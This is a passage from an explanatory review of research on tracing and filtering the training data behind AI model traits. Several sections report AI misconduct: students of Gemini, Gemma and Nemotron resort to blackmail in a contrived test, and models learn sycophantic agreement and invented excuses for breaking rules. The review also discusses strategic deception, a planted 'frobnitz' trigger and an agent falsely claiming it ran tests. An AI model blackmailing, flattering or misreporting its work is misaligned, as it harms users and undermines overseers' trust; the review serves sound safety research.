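The format of the data also affected what the model learned. Claude learned the contents of its constitution better from documents than from conversations with the same information. The researchers suspect that the model may learn from unfamiliar claims in a conversation that the assistant makes things up. In reinforcement learning, adding unused tools and more varied system prompts to ordinary harmful requests gave a small but significant improvement on the tests.

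These results come from one company's models and a limited set of tests. Kutasov's group does not claim that such data would stop a model from learning to cheat when its rewards encourage cheating.

In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, in which some kinds of data generalized much better than others. The effects of the documents about AIs that OpenAI used in mid-training also faded later, while Anthropic's improvements survived reinforcement learning. The reason is unclear because the models, documents and later training all differed.

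### Choosing a change

The best change depends on what is wrong with the data. Any change still needs to be compared with the same change made to random examples. Rewriting random examples raised Gemma's abstention rate by more than five points, so comparing only with the original data would overstate how much the ranking helped.

| Problem | Change to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled data, such as a good prompt with a bad response | Rewrite the response, or swap the label of a preference pair | Whether the model now refuses or abstains too often |
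| Plainly harmful data with nothing useful to teach | Delete it, or penalize the harmful tokens if deletion is not enough | Whether the filter also removed examples of good refusals |
| Useful data with an unwanted trait | Rewrite the responses, using a different model if the original writer passed on the trait; if that costs too much, try inoculation | Whether prompts resembling the training data bring the trait back |
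| Missing data | Add varied examples that explain the reasons for good behavior | Whether the improvement reaches unfamiliar situations and survives later training |

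## Traits that survive filtering

The simplest repair is to delete the responsible examples, but some traits persist even after a developer deletes every example that seems to show them. Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, found this with the everyday habits of an AI assistant, and Google DeepMind found it with traits that models learn from other models.

### Seven habits of an assistant

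Rosser and Lee began with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 as it was after mid-training. To keep repeated training affordable, they fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data with the same mix of categories. They then chose seven behaviors that set the fine-tuned model apart from the mid-trained one:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
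- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- siding with the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers to 100 test questions for each behavior. The researchers ranked the training examples in four ways. EK-FAC was the gradient method. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read every example and scored it from −5 to 5. A probe separated answers that a larger Olmo model had written to show the behavior from answers written to avoid it. The fourth method used the change in activations that fine-tuning had caused:

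score(x) = v · [a_after(x) − a_before(x)]

Here a_before(x) and a_after(x) are the average activations on training example x before and after fine-tuning. The vector v is the average change in activations on test prompts that bring out the behavior, scaled to length 1. An example scores high if its activations moved in the same direction as those on the test prompts.

The researchers removed the top 10% or 25% of each ranking, retrained the model and compared it with one trained after random removal. Filtering clearly affected only refusal.

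Filtering's failure is most surprising for the phrase "Your feelings are valid". Only 50 examples, about 0.2% of the data, combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and about 300 contain "feeling" at all. Yet the model used the phrase just as often after the researchers removed the 2,500 highest-ranked examples. For both-sides framing, they also removed increasing amounts of data in the order of the judge's ranking. The behavior declined, but no faster than when they removed examples at random.

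### A control with a known cause

To check whether the rankings could work at all, Rosser and Lee tested them on their mixture of 12,000 examples, half reckless financial advice and half harmless conversations. Each method removed 6,000 examples.

| Examples removed | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| Ranked by EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
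| Ranked by activation change | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Ranked by probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Ranked by LLM judge | 163 | 0% |
| All bad examples | 0 | 0% |

The judge, the probe and the activation method all worked, so broken tools alone don't explain the failures on assistant habits. EK-FAC did poorly. It removed more of the bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, and with 800 answers per model, its advantage over random removal is only about one standard error. On the mixed advice that Paulo and colleagues studied, EK-FAC had done relatively well for the number of bad examples it removed.

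However, this control is much easier than the main task. A judge could separate reckless financial advice from ordinary chat almost by topic alone, whereas a habit like both-sides framing can appear on any topic. The judge's instructions may also have suited some habits badly. The judge had to ignore the topic and look for indirect signals such as deference, hedging and uncritical reasoning, which have little to do with a habit like using bold text.

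### When any few hundred examples are enough

Filtering can also fail because the dataset contains far more examples of a behavior than the model needs to learn it. If any 500 of the 25,000 examples are enough to teach a habit, the model will still learn it whichever 2,500 the developer deletes. Preventing the habit would require deleting more than 24,500 examples, or 98% of the data. Because removing any single example changes nothing, every example's true influence score is zero, and a ranking of the examples by estimated influence would reflect only noise.

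Filtering can fail despite a good ranking if the examples that teach the habit are redundant, even when there are relatively few of them. Suppose only 1,000 of the 25,000 examples can teach the habit, and any 500 of those are enough. A filter that removes 2,500 examples could remove all 1,000. If it removes 400 of them, it has done four times as well as chance, but the remaining 600 still teach the habit, so the retraining test shows no improvement.

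To see how widely the habits were spread, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the mid-trained model once on only coding problems and once on only reasoning and science problems. Most of the habits appeared both times, even though few coding problems involve ethics or Chinese politics. Bold text and validation of feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase.

Adding the highest-ranked refusal examples to the coding data made the model start refusing again. Refusal therefore depends on identifiable examples, much like the harmful compliance that OLMo 2 learned from its preference data.

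### Habits that were already there

Coding problems might bring out the other habits because the model had already learned them in mid-training. This is hard to check directly because the mid-trained model often doesn't answer the question. It gave a usable assistant answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% for Rosser and Lee's fine-tuned model and 98% for the version that Ai2 released. A low score for a habit may therefore just mean that the model wasn't acting as an assistant.

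The researchers tried to correct for this in three separate ways. They started the model's written reasoning with "Okay, ", a common opening for this model. They counted only the usable answers. They also took responses in which Ai2's released model showed a habit, cut them off just before the habit appeared, and had both the released and the mid-trained model continue them.

The first two corrections brought the mid-trained model closer to the fine-tuned one and eliminated the gap for some habits. Clear gaps remained for bold text, validation of feelings and refusal, the same three habits that were weaker after training on code. The third test suggested that most of the habits were already present before SFT, but that SFT did teach refusal and validation.

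Rosser and Lee's best guess is that most of the habits belong to an assistant persona that the model formed in mid-training. On this account, SFT mainly makes the model adopt the persona more consistently, and almost any assistant data would do that. Because the persona includes all of these habits, deleting the examples that show one habit would leave thousands of others that still bring out the persona, and the habit with it. This is plausible because the mid-training data included an earlier instruction dataset from which Ai2 took part of its SFT data.

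But this account doesn't explain why filtering also didn't remove the habit of validating feelings, which the model seems to have learned from SFT. The researchers also repeated part of the experiment on a model that had not been through mid-training and gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time before fine-tuning. After four times as much fine-tuning as in the earlier experiment, it acted as an assistant and showed mostly the same habits. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially for validation, but still less well than the researchers had expected. Some of the improvement may be spurious, because models that scored low on a habit often also gave fewer usable answers.

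Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markup from their training data, but the share of answers that used bold did not fall either. A reader who attempted a quick replication with Claude disputed this result. In that replication, removing bold from the right part of the data did help, and the original test seemed to have changed only coding data. The mid-trained model also used bold in 69% of its answers when given a chat format, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The reader warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways, but it leaves the original result in doubt.

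Other readers thought the title, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, was too broad, and the researchers agreed that their work doesn't bear on filtering pretraining text. It is also uncertain how well the findings apply to full SFT. Ai2's SFT stage uses about a hundred times as much data, and a model that gives usable answers half the time may not have learned much from individual examples.

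### Seven explanations from Google DeepMind

The same problem matters more for dangerous traits. Google DeepMind's June 2026 post *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* followed the experiment in which SFT accounted for most of Gemini's safety-relevant behavior. It considers seven reasons a trait might survive when developers filter the SFT data.

1. **Mild examples.** The filter misses weak versions of the trait, and the model generalizes from them to stronger ones.
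2. **Subliminal learning.** The responses carry hidden traces of the model that wrote them, whatever their subject.
3. **A persona from pretraining.** The model has read about Gemini's character, and SFT only teaches it that it is Gemini.
4. **A persona inferred from SFT.** The remaining responses still fit an assistant with the trait better than one without it.
5. **A gap in the prompts.** Nothing in the SFT data determines how to act in the test, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.
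6. **Misleading prompts.** Some prompts, such as trick questions, lead to strange generalization even when the responses are perfect.
7. **A trait fixed in pretraining.** Any SFT data would produce an assistant with the trait.

The right repair depends on which of these explanations applies. A stricter filter might catch mild examples, but it would not remove a trait established in pretraining.

### Subliminal learning

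*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al.) reports that a model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences written by another model that preferred them. Misalignment can spread the same way, as it did through number sequences written by a misaligned GPT-4.1. The effect occurs only when the teacher, which writes the data, and the student, which trains on it, share a base model.

A model with two weights shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and the student both start at (0, 0), and learning to prefer owls moves the teacher to (2, 1). On a task unrelated to owls, the model's output is the sum of its weights, so the teacher outputs 3 and the student outputs 0. Training the student to match the teacher's output raises both of its weights equally, to (0.1, 0.1) after the first step. This moves the student closer to the teacher's weights, and so toward a preference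 for owls.

In general, let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and J the matrix of how fast the outputs on the unrelated task change with each weight. A small step of imitation moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. To a first approximation, then, imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student away from what the teacher learned. The argument holds only for small changes from a common starting point. If the student starts elsewhere, it can match the teacher's outputs with quite different weights.

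A judge that looks for bad content can't stop this kind of transfer, because the number sequences contain none. *Subliminal Learning* concludes that filtering out bad behavior might be insufficient. A developer can avoid the effect by using a teacher with a different base model, but other traits that a student inherits from its teacher pass even between unrelated models.

### Replacing the teacher

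Google DeepMind studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT. When a user repeatedly told the model it was wrong, it expressed negative emotion. When asked to summarize documents dated 2026, it sometimes doubted that the year was 2026. It sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test based on Anthropic's scenario.

To find the source of these traits, the team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of responses to them. One set was the original Olmo responses, which models from two other companies had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote another, and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote one each.

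Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini's responses but not with the original Olmo ones. Across the other teachers, students tended to show more of a trait when their teacher did, though they showed less date confusion than their teachers and more blackmail. Negative emotion fell with every teacher, so it seems to depend on something specific to Gemini's SFT prompts or the responses to them.

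The team then changed only part of the data. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts where either set of responses mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either set involved roleplay. Both traits showed the same pattern.

| Responses to the selected prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo data | Trait appears |
| Olmo data | Gemini | Trait disappears |
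| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Trait remains |

Deleting the selected prompts had almost no effect on date confusion, but replacing their responses removed it. Replacing randomly chosen responses reduced date confusion roughly in proportion to the number replaced. Replacing 7% of the data at random would therefore have made little difference, so the choice of prompts mattered.

The difference between deletion and replacement makes sense if the rest of Gemini's responses also hint at an assistant that doubts the date. Deletion leaves nothing in the training data that contradicts this trait, while replacement adds hundreds of examples of an assistant that accepts the date. Luo and colleagues saw a similar advantage when they rewrote responses about unanswerable questions.

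Attribution methods usually estimate the effect of removing a small amount of data, so they are ill-suited to a trait that any large enough subset can produce.

These results narrow the possible explanations for date confusion and blackmail. Both traits changed when only the responses differed, so neither the prompts alone nor pretraining is responsible. Subliminal learning is unlikely because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The three traits also responded differently to the same changes, which is evidence against a single Gemini persona learned in pretraining. The remaining explanations are that the filter misses mild examples or that the model infers a persona from the SFT data. The team could not tell which was correct.

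The blackmail results are harder to interpret than those on dates. Olmo's own SFT model almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so it probably abstained because it wasn't capable enough. Gemini trained on the Olmo data noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other versions, but it was also the least likely to blackmail after noticing. Almost every replacement the team tried affected blackmail, including some unrelated to roleplay, whereas only replacements for the prompts about dates affected date confusion.

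### An open replication

Few people outside Google can train a pretrained Gemini, so Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, repeated the work with openly available models. He trained a Qwen base model on responses from Google's Gemma 3, which expresses a lot of negative emotion, after a judge had removed every response it flagged as containing any. The resulting model still expressed more negative emotion than one trained on Llama's responses. Combining several passes of the judge nearly doubled the deletions, from 1,011 to 1,988 of 20,000, but only lowered the average emotion score from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10, a difference within the variation between runs.

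Conmy also tested whether the student behaved like Gemma because it identified itself as Gemma. He removed all responses that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names. The retrained student no longer identified itself as Gemma but expressed just as much negative emotion.

In the blackmail experiment, the teacher was Gemma 4 and the student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a chat model that rarely blackmailed anyone before this training. Conmy deleted or rewrote the 844 examples that involved roleplay, about 4% of the total.

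| Training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's responses | 25.8% |
| Roleplay examples deleted | 26.2% |
| Roleplay responses rewritten by Qwen3.5 9B | 8.7% |

This closely matches Google DeepMind's result in a different pair of models. But the trait did not transfer to every student. A Qwen base model trained on Gemma's responses blackmailed in at most 1% of trials. A small Llama model did so in about 3%, though it could barely follow the scenario.

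A filter can also fail because the data contains nothing objectionable. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, trained student models on the responses of a model that favored gambles and sometimes made up excuses for breaking a rule against them. The students learned to make such excuses even when trained only on responses to dilemmas where either choice was allowed, so a filter that looked for broken rules would have removed none of that data.

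### Conflicting results on censorship

The third trait Conmy studied was political censorship. The teacher, Qwen3.5 9B, actively denied about 44% of the documented facts in questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. After training on its responses to general prompts, a small Llama base model denied about 35%, compared with 1% before. Filtering out responses on sensitive Chinese subjects could hardly have helped, because a classifier found only four among 20,000. Adding honest answers to 660 questions about China lowered the rate to about 5%. Later experiments suggest that the trait may spread through political content in general, which this classifier was not designed to detect.

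*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (2026), a company report published a month after Google DeepMind's post, reached a more reassuring conclusion. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then compared its answers on sensitive Chinese subjects with its answers on similar events elsewhere, pairing the famine of the Great Leap Forward, for example, with the one in Soviet Ukraine. This let them distinguish a reluctance to discuss China from a reluctance to discuss famines. Four LLM judges scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100.

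On 76 political pairs, DeepSeek scored 45.5 points higher on the Chinese subjects than on the matching ones. The gap for GPT-OSS was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 points after. On all 152 pairs, which also covered economic events such as bank failures, the trained model was again no more censored than the original.

Several differences could explain why censorship spread in Conmy's study but not in Yu and colleagues'. Yu and colleagues used only financial reasoning, while Conmy's prompts covered everything in Olmo's SFT data. Yu's student was also a large, finished assistant that already had its own way of answering political questions, whereas Conmy's was a small base model that still had to learn how to answer anything. Finished assistants are not fully protected, though, since Nemotron still picked up blackmail.

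The DeepSeek data may also have changed the student very little. Another copy of GPT-OSS improved just as much at financial reasoning when Yu and colleagues trained it on its own corrected work. Their company, CTGT, works with the finance industry and has an interest in the result, but it released the prompts, code and models so others can check it. The study is good evidence that training on a narrow skill need not pass on censorship, but it offers little evidence about broader training data or other traits.

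### Finding and removing a hidden trait

Attribution would be more useful if it could reveal which trait a dataset carries before anyone knows what to look for. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) tested this on data from an earlier study, Phantom Transfer. Each dataset conveys a hidden fondness for Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom, even though filters have removed the explicit references. In the earlier study, the trait survived either when another model paraphrased every response or when a judge that knew exactly how the data had been made removed whatever looked suspicious.

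The new method, GradDiff, doesn't require researchers to know the subject in advance. According to an AI-written summary, Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), it labeled the four datasets with British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. These labels suggest the traits are not entirely hidden. A filter that deletes every mention of Britain would leave words like "colour", and a model could learn from that pattern. Rosser had already suspected subtle meaning of this kind, while a Phantom Transfer researcher thought the cause was a persona whose traces are spread through the text in ways people can't interpret.

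Once the trait is known, removing it is easier. Each dataset has about 4,000 documents, and each document has a clean counterpart. Replacing documents with their counterparts generally worked better than deleting them. Part of the benefit came from adding clean data, since replacing random documents helped too. The table shows how often the trained model mentioned the hidden subject after the researchers replaced 1% of the documents, or about 40. MAGIC is the attribution method that differentiates through the whole training run, and SwapMagic is a new version for choosing replacements.

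| How the researchers chose the documents | Mention rate |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| Random | 61% |
| LLM judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

This is a large effect for 40 documents. If the trait had been spread evenly through the data, as in the example where any 500 examples were enough, no choice of 40 would have done much better than a random one. Some traits that look diffuse may therefore depend heavily on documents that a judge can't identify but a sufficiently accurate attribution method can.

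The test was unusually favorable, however, because each document had a clean counterpart, which a developer with a real dataset would not have, and because the teacher and the student were the same model, Gemma 3 12B. Barlark reports that the researchers call the task unrealistically easy, that the methods took a lot of time and computation, and that their first attempts in more realistic settings failed.

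## Whether attribution can find diffuse failures in frontier models

Strategic deception would be one of the hardest faults to trace. A model might mislead people only when it has something to gain and little risk of being caught, so the behavior would be rare and depend on context. It might also come from several training stages. Pretraining text could introduce the idea, SFT responses could shape how the model does it, and reinforcement learning could reward it. To be useful, attribution would have to identify the data behind the behavior accurately enough that changing that data removes it. No experiment described so far has done this in a frontier model. The closest test on a fault that nobody planted examined sycophancy, and the researchers found the cause without finding any responsible examples.

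### A diffuse fault in Olmo 3

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly. They then disputed each answer, using 11 different challenges. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference tuning. Yang and colleagues saw a much smaller increase at this stage on a similar test, so the size of the increase may depend on the questions and how the user pushes back.

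The preference data contained no explicit examples of the behavior. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs. The researchers chose pairs to remove with the probe method that had worked on OLMo 2's harmful compliance, but removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs had little effect. They also used another method to pick the pairs that should make a model most sycophantic. Training on those pairs raised sycophancy barely more than training on a random subset.

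They found the cause by checking which models wrote the responses. In about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the accepted response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. On this test, the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the accepted and rejected labels gave 0.6%.

The loss used in preference tuning helps explain this. If one model writes every accepted response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

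reward = ln(p(response | accepted model) / p(response | rejected model))

Training therefore reinforces whatever distinguishes the two writers, including habits too faint to see in any one pair of responses. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. The label swap is stronger evidence than this correlation, some of which may reflect a gap in general ability, since larger models also tended to be more sycophantic.

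A developer with this problem would learn little from a ranking of 260,000 pairs, but could fix it by changing one of the two writers. Developers can sometimes test datasets, teacher models and reward signals by retraining, because there are few of them.

### The cost of ranking all the data

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee used EK-FAC to score 25,000 examples with a 7-billion-parameter model, which took about two hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors, or about 16 processor-hours. The table extends this figure to larger datasets, assuming that processor time grows in proportion to the number of examples.

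| Examples | Processor-hours | Time on 1,024 processors |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (measured) | 16 | 1 minute |
| 1 million | 640 | 38 minutes |
| 2.5 million, about the size of Olmo 3's full SFT dataset | 1,600 | 1.6 hours |
| 1 billion | 640,000 | 26 days |

Ranking SFT data is therefore affordable for any company that trains large models. The figure for a billion examples is much rougher. Typical web passages are far shorter than the 8,192-token maximum for Rosser and Lee's examples, which would lower the cost. A model with ten times as many parameters would raise it about tenfold. Computing the gradient for a token takes about as much work as training on that token, so scoring an entire pretraining corpus would take roughly as much compute as one more pass of pretraining.

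Developers can avoid some of this by saving gradients while they train. Quirke and colleagues estimate that doing so with their library, Bergson, adds 17% to training time. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes another library that can capture gradients inside a developer's existing training code.

On a single machine with eight A100 processors, Bergson could run EK-FAC on models of up to 14 billion parameters and simple gradient dot products on models of up to 72 billion. It can also spread the work over many machines. But it doesn't yet work on the expert layers in recent mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many of the largest models have this design.

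Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* that a whole pretraining corpus can be searched. Their method, TrackStar, computes a gradient for each passage, corrects it for curvature, compresses it to 65,536 numbers and scales it to length 1. They stored these processed gradients for all 365 million passages used to pretrain an 8-billion-parameter model. Answering a new query then requires computing one gradient and searching the stored ones. The index took up 87 terabytes, and one for Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would need about 3,200 terabytes if its passages were similar in length.

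The researchers tested TrackStar on facts, such as the country where a college is located. For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of TrackStar's ten top-ranked passages stated the fact, compared with 84.5% for keyword search. But when the researchers trained the finished model for one step on each retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about 2.5 times as much as those from keyword search. They used this test because retraining would have taken too much compute. It measures what the finished model can learn from a passage, which may differ from what the model learned from it originally.

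Chang's group also found that a method that works on a small benchmark can fail at scale. They scored each method by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the first sentence that stated the fact. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, scored 0.401 when each search covered about 300 sentences and 0.001 when it covered 19.6 million. Most experiments on planted faults use a few thousand examples, so their results could also fail to hold at scale.

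Compression also lowers accuracy, and the methods that can search a whole corpus are the least accurate ones. In the retraining comparison where EK-FAC reached a rank correlation of 0.257, Quirke and colleagues measured only 0.184 for TrackStar.

Exact differentiation has so far worked at a smaller scale. Quirke's team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly hazardous biology, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on a biosecurity test. Removing the top 10% of tokens and retraining raised the loss on that test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing a random 10%. The method clearly succeeded, but it targeted knowledge, which is easier to remove than a disposition, and the researchers controlled the whole training run.

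### What a score at the final weights can miss

Most methods that are computationally practical use gradients from the finished model, which may reveal little about what it learned early on. Chang and colleagues found that for the most common facts in their study, fewer of the top-ranked passages stated the fact, possibly because the model had learned these facts early and already predicted them well, leaving the relevant passages with tiny gradients. Text that taught a model early in pretraining to deceive could rank low for the same reason. Lee and colleagues found that influence can even change sign during training.

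Later training stages also change the effect of earlier data. Suppose fine-tuning sets a weight to one quarter of its pretrained value plus three quarters of some new target. A pretraining passage that raised the weight by 0.8 then raises it by only 0.2 in the finished model. Across a real network's many weights, fine-tuning preserves some changes better than others, so it can change which passages matter most as well as shrink their effects. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the influence function to trace a fine-tuned model's answers back to pretraining data. Its case study used a model with about 3 billion parameters. A frontier model would need the same correction for preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

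Adding up scores causes a separate problem. Quirke and colleagues note that the methods in their library treat the effect of removing a group of examples as roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one individually. The table shows how this approximation can fail for two sources of data, A and B, that together raise the rate of deception by 10 percentage points.

| How the sources combine | Drop without A | Drop without B | Sum | Drop without both |
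|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds half | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Both are necessary | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Redundant examples follow the second row. A failure that requires both an idea from pretraining and a reward for using it would follow the third, and would be easier to fix because removing either source is enough. A developer can't tell from single-example scores which row applies. The Shapley value accounts for such combinations by averaging over every possible subset of the data, but this takes more than a million training runs for only 20 sources.

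The target is also hard to compute when the behavior is rare. If a model deceives in one answer out of 1,000, ten answers to a question will include a deceptive one only about 1% of the time. The centered scores that Paulo and colleagues used would contain no information about deception for about 99% of questions. A developer could use prompts that bring out the behavior more often, but the ranking might then apply only to those prompts.

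Attribution scores may not be repeatable. Kreer and colleagues searched 400 training sequences for the ones behind a reply from a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Both EK-FAC and their own method gave poor results, and rerunning EK-FAC with the same settings sometimes gave different results.

### An early negative result and later replies

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that they mostly do not. The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. An attribution method succeeded if, given a harmful answer, it ranked a harmful training example first. When half the examples were harmful, the three gradient methods succeeded 82.5% to 95% of the time. With 20 harmful examples among 250, they succeeded 0.1% to 21.2% of the time, while ranking by similarity between activations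 succeeded at least 96% of the time.

One explanation the researchers offered was that damping can cancel the curvature correction. If two directions have curvatures of 0.001 and 0 and the damping constant is 0.1, the method divides by 0.101 and 0.1, which is almost the same as ignoring curvature. Another was that the formula requires fine-tuning to have converged, and it is hard to tell when it has.

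The third argument was that changes in a model's weights may not reflect changes in its behavior. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful data and on harmless data moved its weights equally far, but the harmful data raised its compliance with harmful requests to 91%, while the harmless data left it below 1%. This argument is weaker than the other two because influence functions depend on the direction in which the weights move, and moves of equal length in different directions can have completely different effects.

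Li's group mostly checked whether the top-ranked examples belonged to the right category, but an example can do so and still have little effect on the model. They also didn't test EK-FAC. Paulo and colleagues later used EK-FAC and judged the rankings by retraining, and the examples it ranked highest did cause more misalignment. But later results also partly support the earlier criticism. Jiao and colleagues found no method that was best on every task, and activation similarity again detected unsafe examples better than EK-FAC. Influence functions can work on language models, but success on one kind of data is weak evidence that they will work on another.

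### When the model writes its own training data

Reinforcement learning makes attribution harder still, because the model generates the responses it learns from. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu and Wu, 2025) introduced attribution for this kind of training. Its method scores each piece of experience by its effect on the current round of updates, and the paper uses these scores to filter out harmful experience during training. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies a similar filter to rollouts, the responses that language models generate during training.

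Scores for a single round can have the wrong sign. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, give examples from a game in which a program learns to land a spacecraft. Some actions that steadied the craft looked harmful within their own round but improved the final result. The researchers separate an experience's effect on the weights from its effect on the data collected later. With one update per round, the recursion is

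change after next round = (A + B) × change now

where A carries forward the effect on the weights and B adds the effect on later data.

Liu and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots by retraining with new data. Their estimates had rank correlations of about 0.19 and 0.22 with the true effects, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores later training. Leaving out B made almost no difference and would greatly reduce the computation needed.

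But that comparison covered only two rounds. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.02, leaving out B understates the effect by about 4% after two rounds, but after 50 rounds the true effect is three times the estimate. Liu's group prove that the gap can grow much more slowly if the learning rate is small and keeps falling. In a language model, a rewarded lie might matter mainly because it makes similar lies more likely in later rounds, which is the effect B describes.

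*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution on a language model with a planted cause. Nautiyal used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples introduced the link. During the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, about half the rollouts could earn a large bonus for containing "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched setup, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining lowered the rate of the behavior by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random rollouts changed nothing.

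The gradient methods seemed to work at first, finding the rewarded rollouts at more than four times the rate expected by chance. But ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients, without any information about the behavior, did about as well. The reason lies in how this kind of training scores responses. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, four in this case, and each answer's score is

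(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all four rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the group. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give the same scores as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 8, because the division removes the difference in scale. The size of a step's gradient therefore depends heavily on how many groups had unequal rewards, and the planted bonus made rewards unequal. The methods found the steps where the model was learning something, but not the rollouts from which it learned the code word.

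Scoring each rollout separately gave unstable results. After a correction for the responses' fluency, the direction of the gradient helped identify the behavior in two of three training runs, and its size helped in a different two. For one model, a positive result disappeared with newly generated rollouts. Nautiyal found a consistent signal only in the gradients of the code word's own tokens. Deception has no code word, so it would probably be harder to trace.

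It may be more practical to attribute a behavior to a reward signal or a training environment. OpenAI traced its models' goblin metaphors to a reward signal by comparing the rewards for responses with and without the creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI then removed the faulty reward. Lies are harder to find than the word "goblin" because a developer has to know the truth and can't just search the text. Some environments record the truth. For example, if a coding agent reports that it ran the tests, a developer can check the logs to see whether it did, and then check whether a grader gives false reports higher scores than honest ones.

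### Access to the data

Outsiders can rarely try attribution on a frontier model. Companies publish summaries of their training data, such as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Researchers can learn from these summaries what kinds of data a company used, but attribution methods need the training examples themselves, and usually the model's weights.

Most models with public weights come without their training data, which attribution also needs. The more accurate methods track the training run, so researchers can apply them to a model such as Llama or Qwen only when they fine-tune it themselves. For pretraining, they can only search a public corpus in place of the actual data, as Vetter and colleagues did.

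Developers may lack part of the record too, if they train on responses from another company's model.

### Disagreement about practical use

Some researchers expect attribution to become an ordinary debugging tool. Quirke and colleagues built Bergson partly for that purpose, and Kowal and colleagues hope to make attribution efficient enough to control behavior through data. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages matched facts more closely as models grew and trained longer, and think this could make attribution more useful for debugging newer models. That trend is encouraging for factual errors, but it may not extend to deception, because there may be no passage that corresponds to deceiving people the way a sentence corresponds to a fact.

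Rosser and Lee are more cautious, because filtering failed on most of the broad habits they tested. Jiao and colleagues question when attribution is needed, since a good classifier often does as well. Blank and colleagues provide the best evidence for this caution, because the fault they studied arose naturally in a full preference dataset and persisted after almost a quarter of the data was removed.

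Other researchers have taken different approaches. Li and colleagues recommend working on methods based on a model's internal representations. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a persona feature that could serve as an early warning during training. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reduced blackmail by writing better training data, without first finding the text that had caused it.

OpenAI changed the reward, Google DeepMind changed the teacher, and Anthropic added new examples. All three changes fit this last approach better than the first, and none relied on ranking individual examples by influence. Companies may use such rankings without publishing the results, but there is no public case in which one fixed a frontier model.

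### What a convincing demonstration would involve

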